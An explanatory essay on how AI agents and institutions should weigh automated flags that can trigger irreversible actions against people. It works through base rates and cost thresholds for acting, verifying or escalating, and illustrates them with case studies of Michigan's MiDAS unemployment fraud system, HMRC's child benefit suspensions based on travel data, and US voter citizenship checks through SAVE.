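# How AI agents should treat automated flags that trigger irreversible actions against people

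## The choice between acting, verifying and escalating

Banks, insurers, public agencies and online platforms use automated systems to flag people and events for action, such as a suspicious payment, a doubtful insurance claim, a voter who may not be a citizen, or an object on camera that resembles a gun. The flag may go to an employee or trigger a fixed rule. Increasingly, it goes to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can look things up, write to databases and send instructions to other software. Some agents can also freeze an account or report a person to the authorities, and the person affected may never recover what they lost.

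Suppose a retail bank's monitoring software flags a customer for structuring, the offence of splitting up cash to avoid the reports that banks must make to the government on large deposits. She has paid in cash four times in a week, each time a little under the reporting threshold. She may be laundering money, or she may own a hairdressing salon and bank her takings every other day. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sketch an agent for this kind of work. It reads the case file and transaction history, drafts a narrative and recommends an outcome, and a human analyst approves every outcome. The agent may not freeze the account, contact the customer or file a report. Another bank could let the agent freeze the account seconds after the alert.

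The monitoring software here is the *upstream system*, the automated system that produces a flag, score or classification. A *flag* is an output that marks a person or event as probably belonging to a category that calls for action. The *downstream agent* receives the flag and can act on it, and may be an AI agent, an official or an organisation. The salon owner is the *affected person* because the action falls on her, though she is neither the agent's user nor its operator. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that an operator can hold a complete technical record of what its agent did while the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected.

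The downstream agent has five options, some of which it can combine:

- It can take an *adverse action*, a step that takes away money, a right, a service or liberty.
- It can take a *holding action*, a limited and temporary step such as delaying one payment while someone checks the flag.
- It can verify the flag itself.
- It can *escalate*, which means passing the decision to a person with the authority, time and evidence to decide otherwise.
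- It can leave the customer alone.

Verification and escalation can both fail to provide a real check. *Independent verification* uses evidence or methods that do not share the upstream system's likely errors. An agent could check the salon's till records, for example, since rereading the same four deposits could repeat the original error. Shi and DiFranzo coded 63 public papers and documents about agents and found a clearly independent checker in only four. They did not automatically count a second call to the same model as independent. Escalation fails in a similar way when the reviewer approves everything. *Deference*, the tendency to adopt an upstream output without checking it, affects human reviewers as well as software. Hsu and colleagues would therefore use approval logs to classify a bank's agent, treating it as more autonomous than its settings suggest if reviewers accept its proposals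 by reflex.

### From a flag to a probability

How likely a flag is to be correct depends on the *base rate*, the share of the screened population that is in the flagged category. A bank might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. If its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it flags 900 fraudulent accounts and misses 100 (*false negatives*). It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest accounts (*false positives*). Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, so the detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8.3%.

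The vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, since it classifies 989,910 of the million accounts correctly. A detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate. The agent needs to know how likely this particular flag is to be right, and eleven out of twelve flags are wrong.

A score attached to the flag can mislead in the same way. Engineers often train detectors on samples with extra fraud in them, because fraud is rare and they need examples. If 10% of the training accounts were fraudulent, the same detector would produce ten correct flags for every false one, and a score calibrated on that sample would put the probability of fraud at 91%. On the bank's live accounts, the probability is still 8.3%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for correcting the score. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the score by the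 new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Here, 10 to 1, times 1/999, divided by 1/9, is about 0.09 to 1, or a probability of 8.3%. The formula holds only if the mix of fraudulent and honest accounts is all that has changed. If fraudsters have changed their methods since the training data was collected, correcting for the base rate will not make the score accurate.

Designers can reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, or the reverse. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how Gmail's engineers tuned its spam filter to misfile only 0.05% of good mail and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox, because users mind losing a real message far more than deleting an unwanted one. A downstream agent inherits a similar tradeoff from whoever tuned the upstream system, who may have had a very different action in mind.

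### The cost of each option

Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *H* the harm from acting on a wrong flag, *L* the loss from not acting on a right one, and *v* the cost of a reliable check. A correct outcome costs nothing beyond any check. In this example, *H* is $5,000, *L* is $2,000 and *v* is $30, perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time.

| Option | Cost if the flag is right | Cost if the flag is wrong | Average cost | Average cost at *p* = 8.3% |
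|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *H* | (1 − *p*)*H* | $4,587 |
| Leave alone | *L* | 0 | *pL* | $165 |
| Check, then decide correctly | *v* | *v* | *v* | $30 |

Acting beats leaving alone when (1 − *p*)*H* is smaller than *pL*, and rearranging gives

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

This is the basic result of cost-sensitive classification, the study of decisions in which different errors have different costs. Elkan derives a more general form in which correct decisions can also have costs. With the figures above, the threshold is 5,000/7,000, or 71.4%.

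Checking beats leaving alone when *v* is smaller than *pL*, so when *p* is above *v/L*. It beats acting when *v* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*H*, so when *p* is below 1 − *v/H*. Between those two bounds the agent should check:

*v/L* < *p* < 1 − *v/H*.

In the example, the agent should ignore flags with a probability of fraud below 1.5%, act without a check only above 99.4%, and check everything in between. Over all 10,890 flags, freezing every account would do $49.95 million of harm to honest customers, ignoring every flag would lose $1.8 million to fraud, and checking every flag would cost about $327,000. Some range of probabilities is worth checking unless a check costs more than *HL*/(*H* + *L*), here about $1,429.

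The upper bound also appears in research on language models. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models an agent that makes a prediction and either acts on it or hands the decision to a human. Handing over has a labour cost *c*ₗ, and acting on a wrong prediction has a cost *c*w. If the prediction is correct with probability *p*, the agent should hand over when *c*ₗ is less than (1 − *p*)*c*w, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*w. This threshold is 1 − *v/H* when *v* is the labour cost and *H* is the cost of the error. The agent cannot choose to do nothing, so the model has no counterpart to the lower bound.

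DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in experiments that thresholds differ widely among language models. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of *p* raises the average cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. With a threshold as high as 99.4%, even small biases matter. An agent that overrates every flag by five percentage points would start freezing accounts without checking at a true probability of 94.4%. A freeze at that probability causes an average harm of $280, which a $30 check would have avoided.

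Acting on a weak flag is sometimes the right choice. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing an honest payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Elkan also credits the bank with $20 for each fraud it stops and 2% of each honest payment it approves. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%, even though the payment is almost certainly honest. The same suspicion might lead a bank to refuse one payment or freeze a whole account, but *H* is larger for the freeze, so a flag strong enough to justify the refusal may be far too weak to justify the freeze.

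Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. *L* should include only the loss that acting would have prevented. If the fraudster has already withdrawn $1,200 of the $2,000, a freeze can save at most $800, so *L* is $800.

The calculation so far assumes a check that never errs. Doctors have to account for errors whenever they order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* traces the standard analysis of this problem to Pauker and Kassirer, who showed how an imperfect test splits the single threshold for treating a patient into two, one between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating immediately. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold.

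The same condition can make a check on a flag useless. A $30 check that is right 95% of the time, on fraudulent and honest accounts alike, would confirm 855 of the 900 correct flags and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones. A confirmed flag would then have a 63% chance of being right, which is still below 71.4%. The agent should not freeze the account even after the check confirms the flag, so the bank has wasted its $30. If the check were right 99% of the time on honest accounts, it would confirm only about 100 false flags. A confirmed flag would then have about a 90% chance of being right, and freezing the account would be cheaper.

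Both figures rest on the assumption that the check and the detector make mistakes independently. If both tools rely on the same wrong database entry, the check will confirm the false flags that entry caused, and the agent will become more confident without having better evidence.

### Degrees of reversibility

*H* depends on how much of the harm anyone can undo. An *irreversible action* is one for which all or most of the harm remains after the decision is withdrawn. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, uses the word for actions that have no compensating step or whose compensation costs too much. The paper separates the agent's own state of information, which software can always roll back, from changes to the outside world, which it can only partly roll back. If the bank's monitoring system sends a *retraction*, a notice that an earlier flag was wrong,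 the agent can drop the flag from its working record at once, but the salon owner will still have missed a rent payment.

Hsu and colleagues grade twelve classes of agent action by how reversible they are. They rate a recommendation as fully reversible, a hold or a blocked card as partially reversible, and a suspicious-activity report to the government as irreversible with legal effect. A bank can use such a list to set permissions, allowing some classes and forbidding others. The list is less useful for judging a particular case, because the same freeze can be a nuisance for one customer and a disaster for another. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far someone could reverse them by trying.

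How irreversible an action against a person is depends mainly on how long correction takes, how much of the harm it repairs, and whether the person learns of the action at all. Bank of America's handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits illustrates all three. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with the US consumer-finance regulator in which the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, the bank froze cardholders' accounts based solely on an automated fraud filter. People went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. Some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed, and releasing the money later does not reverse an eviction. In some cases the bank never told cardholders in California about the freeze, and people who don't know why their card stopped working will struggle to object.

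In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block, which it lifted once cardholders confirmed their identity with the bank. Before that, it had generally sent Californians to the state employment agency to confirm their identity, and in August 2020 that agency was answering and resolving 1% of its incoming calls. The change made the action easier to reverse but did not make the flags more accurate, and the bank kept relying on the filter until June.

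In the cost rule, *H* is roughly the harm per day times the days until correction, plus any harm that restoration cannot repair. At $100 a day, a 50-day freeze produces the $5,000 in the example. If the bank could reliably correct its mistakes within two days, *H* would fall to $200, and the threshold for acting when no check is available would fall from 71.4% to 9.1%. If the 50-day freeze also led to an eviction that cost the tenant $20,000, *H* would be $25,000 and the threshold 92.6%. The agent can seldom know in advance which customers are a week from eviction, so it has to use an average that includes them.

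Irreversible actions appear to be a small part of what agents do now. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of an outside program by an agent) appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls. This figure gives little idea of how often agents do lasting harm to third parties. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, the sample came from one provider's customers, almost half of the calls were for software engineering, and an email to a customer counted as irreversible.

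### The value of waiting

When an action cannot be undone and better information is coming, postponing the decision has value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about the natural environment, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it in a two-period model. In the model, an authority can permanently develop a tract of land now, or preserve it and decide again in the next period, when it will know what each use of the land is worth.

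If the authority develops now, it is stuck with developed land whether that proves good or bad. If it waits, it can pick the better use once it knows. Write *D* for the future value of the developed land and *W* for that of the preserved land. Then

E[max(*D*, *W*)] ≥ max(E[*D*], E[*W*]),

where E stands for the average over what might happen. Choosing after one knows is, on average, at least as good as choosing on the averages. The gap between the two sides is the quasi-option value, or simply option value, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

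For the bank's flags, where *p* is 8.3%, an agent that must decide today does best to leave the account alone, at an average loss of $165. An agent that could first learn the truth for free would lose nothing, so a perfect check is worth at most $165 to the bank. That value peaks at $1,429 when *p* is 71.4%, where acting and leaving the account alone have the same average loss.

The argument for waiting holds only if new information arrives, so leaving an alert in a queue that nobody reads has no option value. Fisher states that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn more as a condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

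Waiting is also useful only if it leaves both choices open. That is usually true of a wild valley, which will still be there next year, but a fraudulent transfer may go through tonight. If $1,900 of the $2,000 would leave the account before the analyst finished, a check could save only the last $100. At a probability of 8.3%, saving that $100 is worth about $8, which is less than the check costs.

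A holding action deals with this by stopping the one payment while the analyst works. Suppose the delay costs an honest customer $20 a day, and a fraudulent payment would be lost in full if released. Holding the payment then costs less on average than releasing it, provided the analyst reaches an answer within about a week. After that, the harm to the eleven in twelve customers who are honest outweighs the fraud prevented, so a hold needs an expiry date.

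### Where the rule runs out

In medicine the threshold for acting can be very low. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that in countries where malaria is endemic, a child's fever alone justifies treatment when no test is available, because the disease can kill and the drug is fairly cheap. The child who bears the risk of unnecessary treatment is also the one it might save. With flags, however, the salon owner bears the harm of a wrongful freeze, while the bank or the public gains from a justified one.

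An operator can therefore follow the rule and still reach a bad answer if it counts only its own costs. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the bank one extra phone call, worth $25. The threshold for acting drops to 1.2%, and a $30 check is never worth buying. Freezing all 10,890 accounts now costs the bank about $250,000, less than the $327,000 it would pay for checks, but the customers still lose $49.95 million.

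The CFPB's findings about Bank of America fit this pattern. In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank acknowledged that telling real fraud from false alarms would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume. Under the legal test the CFPB applied, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An agent that applies the cost rule should likewise include the affected person's losses in *H*, regardless of how much its operator would have to pay.

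A deeper objection is that the agent shouldn't decide by calculating costs at all. Above 99.4%, the rule has the agent freeze accounts without a check, so for every thousand accounts frozen, up to six innocent people lose their money before anyone has looked at their case. On one view, an institution owes each of them notice and a chance to answer, and saving $30 per person doesn't justify withholding these, especially when the saving goes to somebody else. Defenders of the calculation can answer that hearings take staff time that might prevent worse harm elsewhere, and that American courts also weigh cost when deciding how much of a hearing the Constitution requires.

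The two positions conflict less in practice than in principle. A designer can require notice and a way to challenge every adverse action, and use the thresholds only to decide which flags to check beforehand. People who know about a freeze can get it corrected sooner, which also lowers *H*. Published designs rarely go that far. Of the 63 papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, two clearly described a way to repair an action's effects, and one clearly described a way for a person to contest it. A single researcher did the coding, and some systems may have controls that their makers have not published.

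## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, software at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could accuse people of benefit fraud, set a penalty and start collecting the money before any employee looked at the case. The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), both raised the fraud flags and acted on them. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, the agency later acknowledged that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people while running without human backup.

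### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The agency started building MiDAS with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, describes how the software handled suspected fraud.

MiDAS first looked for claims that conflicted with other records, such as the wages an employer had reported. One source of false conflicts was "income spreading", which averages a person's pay over a quarter. Suppose a cook earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so the cook's truthful reports of no income look like lies. An agency employee could have caught such an error at this point by asking the employer for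 weekly payroll records.

Next, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question and space for a statement. Fixed if-then rules produced a finding of fraud if the person gave certain answers or didn't reply. But many people had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier, and the agency posted some questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and mailed others to old addresses. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence of fraud, and a phone call would often have been a better test.

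Fraud also requires intent, and a mismatch in the records can show at most that someone received too much. The Sixth Circuit's judges wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about a claimant's intent. A caseworker could have separated honest mistakes from fraud before the agency imposed a penalty. Under Michigan law at the time, the penalty could reach 400% of the benefits. *Automated Stategraft*, an article by Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, gives the example of someone who had received $10,000 and would be billed $50,000 plus interest. The legislature later cut the maximum penalty to 100%.

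The accused had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. MiDAS then mailed monthly demands, set up payment plans and began intercepting tax refunds, while staff arranged to take money from people's wages. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts testimony from the head of the unit that collected overpayments, who had no power to stop a collection. When callers disputed the finding itself, her staff could not change it and told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

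Protesting on time did not always stop the agency from taking people's money. Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, and in December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) records that he protested within the deadline and that the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not review the information he had sent until September 2015, when it declared its findings void. It later returned the money.

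Waiting for that review would have cost the state very little. Bauserman's benefits had ended nine months before the first notice, so no further payments were at risk, and the state could have intercepted a later refund if he did owe the money. Some claimants did lose benefits they were still receiving, but in cases like his the agency had no urgent reason to act, unlike a bank that sees a transfer leaving an account.

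### What the figures count

Critics of MiDAS most often cite an error rate of 93%. It comes from a review of 22,427 fraud findings and means that about 20,900 of them were wrong. Precision was therefore about 7%, slightly worse than that of the imaginary bank detector. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) rounds the number of findings to 22,000 and attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, whereas Government Technology reports that the agency itself admitted to a similar number of false accusations.

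This review did not cover every fraud finding from the period. Staff had some part in about 28,000 others, which Government Technology says had a lower but still significant error rate. Kohl counts more than 60,000 findings and applies the 93% error rate to all of them, which would make about 56,000 wrong. But Kohl also puts the number of people wrongly accused at 40,000, as does the news site Bridge Michigan.

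Part of the gap could come from people who received more than one finding, as Bauserman did. The 93% probably also applies only to the fully automated cases. If each finding concerned a different person, 40,000 false accusations would require about 19,000 errors among the remaining 38,000 findings, or about half, which fits the description of the cases that staff had handled.

The Auditor General also reported that judges sided with the agency in 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a local television report. This figure can't confirm or refute the 93%, because it excludes fraud cases and covers only people who appealed. The audit also found a backlog of more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015, so correcting a wrong decision could take a long time.

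### The right to a hearing

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long treated welfare benefits as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Recipients must learn the reasons in time to answer them, and must be able to speak to an impartial decision maker and question the witnesses against them. The Court reasoned that someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while contesting the decision.

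*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned disability benefits, and this time the Court allowed the government to stop payments before a full hearing. Recipients could already see the evidence and answer in writing, a hearing with back pay was available later, and eligibility did not depend on being poor. To decide how much process a person is owed, the Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
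2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an added safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

These are close to the terms of the cost rule. The private interest corresponds to *H*, the harm from acting on a wrong flag. Let *e* be the amount by which a hearing lowers the chance of a wrongful decision, and *c* its cost to the government, including any benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime. On a purely financial reading of *Mathews*, the state should hold the hearing when

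*eH* > *c*.

If hearings had caught only half of MiDAS's errors in the fully automated cases, *e* would have been about 0.465. A hearing would then have been worth up to $465, even if each wrongful seizure did just $1,000 of lasting harm.

The legal test differs from the cost rule in who gets a hearing. Courts apply *Mathews* to how a procedure works across cases in general, so a state can't drop the hearing for one claimant because a program is 99.5% sure of that claimant's guilt. Unlike the cost rule, the test also assumes that people will get at least some notice and some chance to answer. It mostly determines the form and timing of each.

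### Bauserman's case and the federal lawsuit

Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position, relying on the due process clause in Michigan's constitution. The two sides argued for seven years over whether the case could go ahead.

The first dispute was over the six-month deadline for claimants to act. In 2017 the state's Court of Appeals ruled that the plaintiffs had missed it. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, holding that the six months begin when the state takes the property. That made Bauserman's claim timely, because he had lost his refund only three months before suing, though he had received his notice nine months before. The ruling also excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before March 9, 2015, although MiDAS had by then been running for 17 months.

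The second dispute was over whether the plaintiffs could seek damages. In July 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The court found that ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy here, because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take their property without due process. The dissenters objected to the damages remedy, and two of them argued that only the legislature may create such a right to sue. Because the case had not reached trial, the court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not decide whether the use of MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

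The state settled for $20 million three months later. In its announcement, the State of Michigan acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people who could share in the money. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* puts the group at about 3,000 people, fewer than one in ten of the estimated 40,000. That averages under $7,000 each before legal fees. A court approved the deal only in January 2024. The state had also refunded money to many people outside the settlement. But Kohl reports that in 2024 the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, including people who had never received the notice.

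A separate federal lawsuit, filed in 2017, targeted individual officials and the contractors who helped build MiDAS. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim against the officials proceed. It relied on *Goldberg* and similar cases, and held that it made no difference that a computer rather than a person had triggered the loss of benefits.

The case narrowed as evidence came in. The district court refused to let the plaintiffs represent a larger class, and by 2023 only four people's claims against two senior officials were before the appeals court. The state had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of the four. It had taken their money months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. The judges voted two to one to grant the officials qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.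 The majority called MiDAS hard to defend as policy but found no earlier case similar enough to this one. The dissenting judge argued that the injury happened when MiDAS issued the finding, so a later chance to appeal could not cure it. Claims against two contractors, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, were still pending.

### Incentives and the agency's defence

A wrongful freeze cost the bank in the example very little, but Michigan's agency could make money from a wrongful fraud finding. If an innocent person missed the deadline and paid, the state got the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times their amount. Acting on a wrong flag then has a negative cost for the operator in the cost table, so acting looks best at any level of precision. If the person contested the finding and won, the agency usually had to return what it had taken, and Kohl notes that it pays no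 interest on late payments to claimants.

Kohl reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. Some of this money may have come from real fraud, and the increase alone does not show that anyone designed the system to overcharge people. But because the fund was growing, managers had no reason to suspect a problem from the agency's accounts.

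The agency had serious reasons to automate. According to Carr, Michigan's unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and that it had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hoped software would find more of this money with fewer staff.

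The leaders of Michigan's unemployment agency also believed the law allowed them to automate fraud decisions. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system could not make fraud findings, and that each finding required a full investigation in which the claimant could first rebut the allegations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit on automation. The department formally found a violation that November. Other federal law already required agencies to verify certain computer matches before cutting benefits, regardless of what the manuals said about automation.

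Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy group, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The record doesn't show whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey switched off the automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

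That autumn the agency said that employees would double-check MiDAS's findings. A second audit, covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), concluded that the agency still had to do more to tell people why it was accusing them. Employee review was also a limited safeguard. Staff had already taken part in about 28,000 of the earlier findings, and many of those were wrong too. An employee who looks only at the averaged wages and the unanswered questionnaire is relying on the same evidence the software used.

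The agency later had the opposite problem of too little protection against fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that, according to a later audit, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic.

### Child benefit and travel records in the UK

A decade after MiDAS, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

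The records came mainly from information that airlines collect before departure, so they could show someone leaving on a flight they never took. They also missed returns by other routes. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* describes families who flew out of Belfast, returned to Dublin and drove home across a border with no routine passport checks. HMRC knew that the data could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the person still had a job in the UK, which removed about one in eight matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

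When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. It told the auditors that experienced staff were not available and that the search was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. In its answer to the UK Parliament (2025), the government said the reason was streamlining. HMRC also began using five years of travel data instead of one, and noticed the change only after the expansion had begun.

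By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. As of April 2026, it had accepted 14,156 (59%) as eligible or removed them after a PAYE check, and confirmed 9,010 (38%) as ineligible. The other 628 cases were still open. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gave an earlier count of about 13,700 wrongful suspensions and 9,600 ineligible claimants. HMRC's April totals for eligible and ineligible claimants are inexact because it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through, and ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

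The missing check accounts for only part of the damage. A simplified version that HMRC brought back that autumn cleared 5,327 people, or 38% of those wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments even if HMRC had run that check first, because HMRC stopped payments on the same day it asked for evidence. The pilot had worked the same way and suspended 1,411 eligible claimants.

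HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, since an employee carried out each suspension. This human step gave families little protection because the employees lacked the piece of evidence most likely to show that a match was wrong. Many families then faced a 14-page form with 73 questions.

Waiting for an answer would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates this round of enquiries saved. At 2026–27 rates, four weeks of child benefit for two children comes to about £180. If all 9,010 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for four more weeks would have cost about £1.6 million, which HMRC could have tried to recover.

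HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025, apologised, and restored and backdated the payments of people it found eligible. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week, rising to 100 in the second half of April, and planned to expand further if the results were good. Staff now check PAYE first, and the travel data include ferries and trains. Claimants have a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything, and those who miss that deadline have another month before it makes a final decision.

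## Voter citizenship checks through the SAVE database

In 2025 the US government began comparing state voter rolls with Social Security records to find noncitizens. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, and falsely claiming citizenship in order to register is a crime. The checks run through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a service of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Social Security records, like HMRC's travel data, exist for another purpose and can be a poor guide to someone's current status. But SAVE cannot remove voters from the rolls. It sends a flag to the state, which usually passes it to a county, and the county decides what happens to the voter.

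### How a search produces a flag

Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for public benefits. According to *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), a federal appeals court order, SAVE mainly searched DHS's own immigration records for nearly four decades. Officials had to look people up one at a time by immigration number. States could check voters this way, but they often didn't have the numbers, and most people born in the US don't have one.

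In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local officials free access to citizenship checks. Two months later DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole lists of voters. ProPublica, which investigated the rollout with The Texas Tribune (2026), obtained a recording of an official boasting that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

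A state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. The Social Security Administration (SSA) compares these with its master file and returns a citizenship code, along with a note of which details matched. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes what happens next:

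- If the SSA lists the voter as a citizen, SAVE reports this and the search ends.
- If the SSA's code points to a noncitizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems. An analyst then reviews the case by hand if those systems do not confirm citizenship.
- If the code points to a noncitizen and no immigration number is available, the search ends, and SAVE asks the state to resubmit the case with the number.

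The main weakness is the SSA's citizenship code, which can be out of date. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and they don't have to tell the SSA about their new status until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who got a number at 25 and became a citizen at 35 could still be listed as a foreigner until retirement. DHS has naturalisation records that would settle many such cases, but SAVE needs an immigration number to search them.

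Some people also become citizens without applying. The Washington Times (2026) reports that common errors in SAVE's manual checks involve children who held green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent. Others were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of their citizenship.

These errors fall mostly on citizens born abroad, so even when the error rate across all voters is tiny, it can be much higher among naturalised citizens. DHS's internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 warned that inaccurate SSA data could produce "incomplete or false results".

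### How Missouri, St. Louis and Texas responded

Missouri used SAVE to check about 6,000 voters whose citizenship it already had some reason to doubt. In early November 2025, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, sent Missouri and four other states corrected results showing that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens.

Missouri sent the updated lists to its counties and told them to temporarily bar the flagged voters from voting while the state verified the results. County clerks recognised neighbours, colleagues and people they had helped to register at naturalisation ceremonies on the lists. In Boone County, one of the clerk's staff had registered the second voter on the list at his naturalisation ceremony and initialled his form.

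In January 2026 the state sent counties shorter lists and told them to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged by mistake. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 people to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. The state did not explain the change, but USCIS had told it that one voter's result was different because SAVE could now search passport records.

Missouri had little need to suspend flagged voters pending verification. The midterm elections were a year away, so a noncitizen could do little harm by staying on the roll for two more months. But a suspended citizen could have missed a local election, and the state could not have restored that vote. When reporters asked Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the flags, he said that was a "good point".

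The Board of Election Commissioners for the city of St. Louis, which is separate from St. Louis County, followed its attorney's advice and changed nobody's status. If the city's list was as inaccurate as the county's, at least four in five of the people the board avoided suspending were citizens. The board could still have removed noncitizens later, using the better information that arrived in January.

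Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. It told counties to treat the flags as "weak matches" that needed investigation. The Texas Tribune reports that the state contrasted these flags with confirmed death records, which let a county remove a voter without further inquiry.

This was a better rule than Missouri's, because nobody lost their registration because of a flag alone. But many clerks did not know how to investigate citizenship, and some just sent notices asking for proof. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes the notice Denton County sent to Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old who rarely misses an election. It gave him 30 days to produce a document such as a passport, birth certificate or naturalisation certificate. The county cancelled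 his registration even though he was a citizen.

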